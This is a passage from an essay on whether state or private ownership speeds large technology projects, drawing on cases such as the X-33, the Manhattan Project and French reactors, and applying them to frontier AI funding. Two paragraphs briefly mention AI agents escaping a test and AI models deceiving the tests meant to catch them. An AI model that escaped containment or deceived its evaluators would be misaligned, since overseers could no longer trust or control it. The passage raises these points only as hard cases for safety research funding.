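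Combining public money with a private builder worked for cargo but failed for the X-33, a test vehicle for a reusable spaceship. NASA chose Lockheed Martin to develop it in 1996, and the company agreed to share the cost. NASA spent $912 million and Lockheed Martin $357 million, and NASA cancelled the project in 2001 before the vehicle flew. NASA had chosen a single winner before anyone knew whether the vehicle's new fuel tank would work. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project made a similar early commitment.

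Researchers can reduce this bias by counting every attempt. Megginson and Netter describe a study by Jonathan Karpoff of 35 government and 57 private expeditions to the Arctic between 1819 and 1909. The private expeditions made more of the major discoveries, and most of the tragedies happened on government ones. Private expeditions still did better when Karpoff allowed for other differences between the two groups. The study is unusually relevant because the explorers were rivals looking for something new and it includes those who failed. But an expedition was a small venture with a few ships, so the study is better evidence about a research team than about a data centre.

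During the Second World War, the US government seized shares in American companies from owners in enemy countries, so it came to own the companies for reasons unrelated to their performance. In a study of 17 such companies, also in the survey, performance after the war didn't differ significantly from that of private companies. This suggests that the poor record of state companies elsewhere is partly due to which companies governments choose to own and what they ask of them. But with only 17 companies, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

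The five cases of new technology have similar problems, and adding more famous examples would not solve them. A fair study would need to list large projects as they began, record their original budgets and schedules, and follow all of them to the end.

### What carries over to AI?

In most of these programmes, the government or a captive customer supplied money that investors wouldn't. Investors are currently willing to fund frontier AI. If OpenAI kept losing money at the rate of its latest quarter, its losses would exceed the full cost of the Manhattan Project, in today's prices, in less than ten months. The French reactors cost more, but EDF spread that cost over more than 20 years. Government funding for work that investors already fund would therefore do little to speed up frontier progress, unless those investors stopped funding it.

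Public money could make more difference to work that has few paying customers, such as protecting models from theft or preventing AI agents from escaping a test. A government could copy the cargo programme by paying at least two teams as they reach milestones and promising to buy the result. For example, it could hire professional hackers to attack a secure data centre and pay the builder only if the hackers failed.

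This would be harder for other kinds of safety research. NASA could easily tell whether a capsule had reached the space station, but an agency that paid for a test of deception in AI models might not know for years whether the test had missed something. The agency could ask independent researchers to train deceptive models and see how many the test caught, but a more capable model might deceive people in ways the researchers hadn't thought of.

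The French example applies better to the buildings and power supplies that AI needs than to its chips. A government could approve one design for a data centre and its power plant, then let builders repeat it on many sites. Building dozens of reactors to the same design made sense because a reactor can run for 40 years or more, but a government that ordered five years' supply of today's AI chips would soon own outdated ones.

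The studies of Celera and Bell suggest that later inventors benefit when they can use a discovery freely. A government could pay AI developers to share safety methods or require them to license their patents on those methods. Doing the same for the most capable models would probably speed up research too, particularly at small companies, but it would also help rivals catch up. Licensing Bell's transistor patents carried less of that risk. An order to license patents also might not reveal much, because patents are already public and AI developers keep many of their most valuable methods secret.

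Groves also had an easier time hiring than a state AI project would. Most of the physicists he recruited wanted to help win the war, and their main alternative employers were universities. A state AI project would have to compete with companies offering millions of dollars.

None of these cases gives a good estimate of how much faster or slower AI would develop under another owner. The bomb, the reactors, the cargo flights and the genome each had a goal that engineers could define before they started and outsiders could check had been met. Frontier AI developers have no agreed end point, and they change their plans when a new method works. A state laboratory could meet every date in a five-year plan and still fall behind if a company found a better method in the second year.
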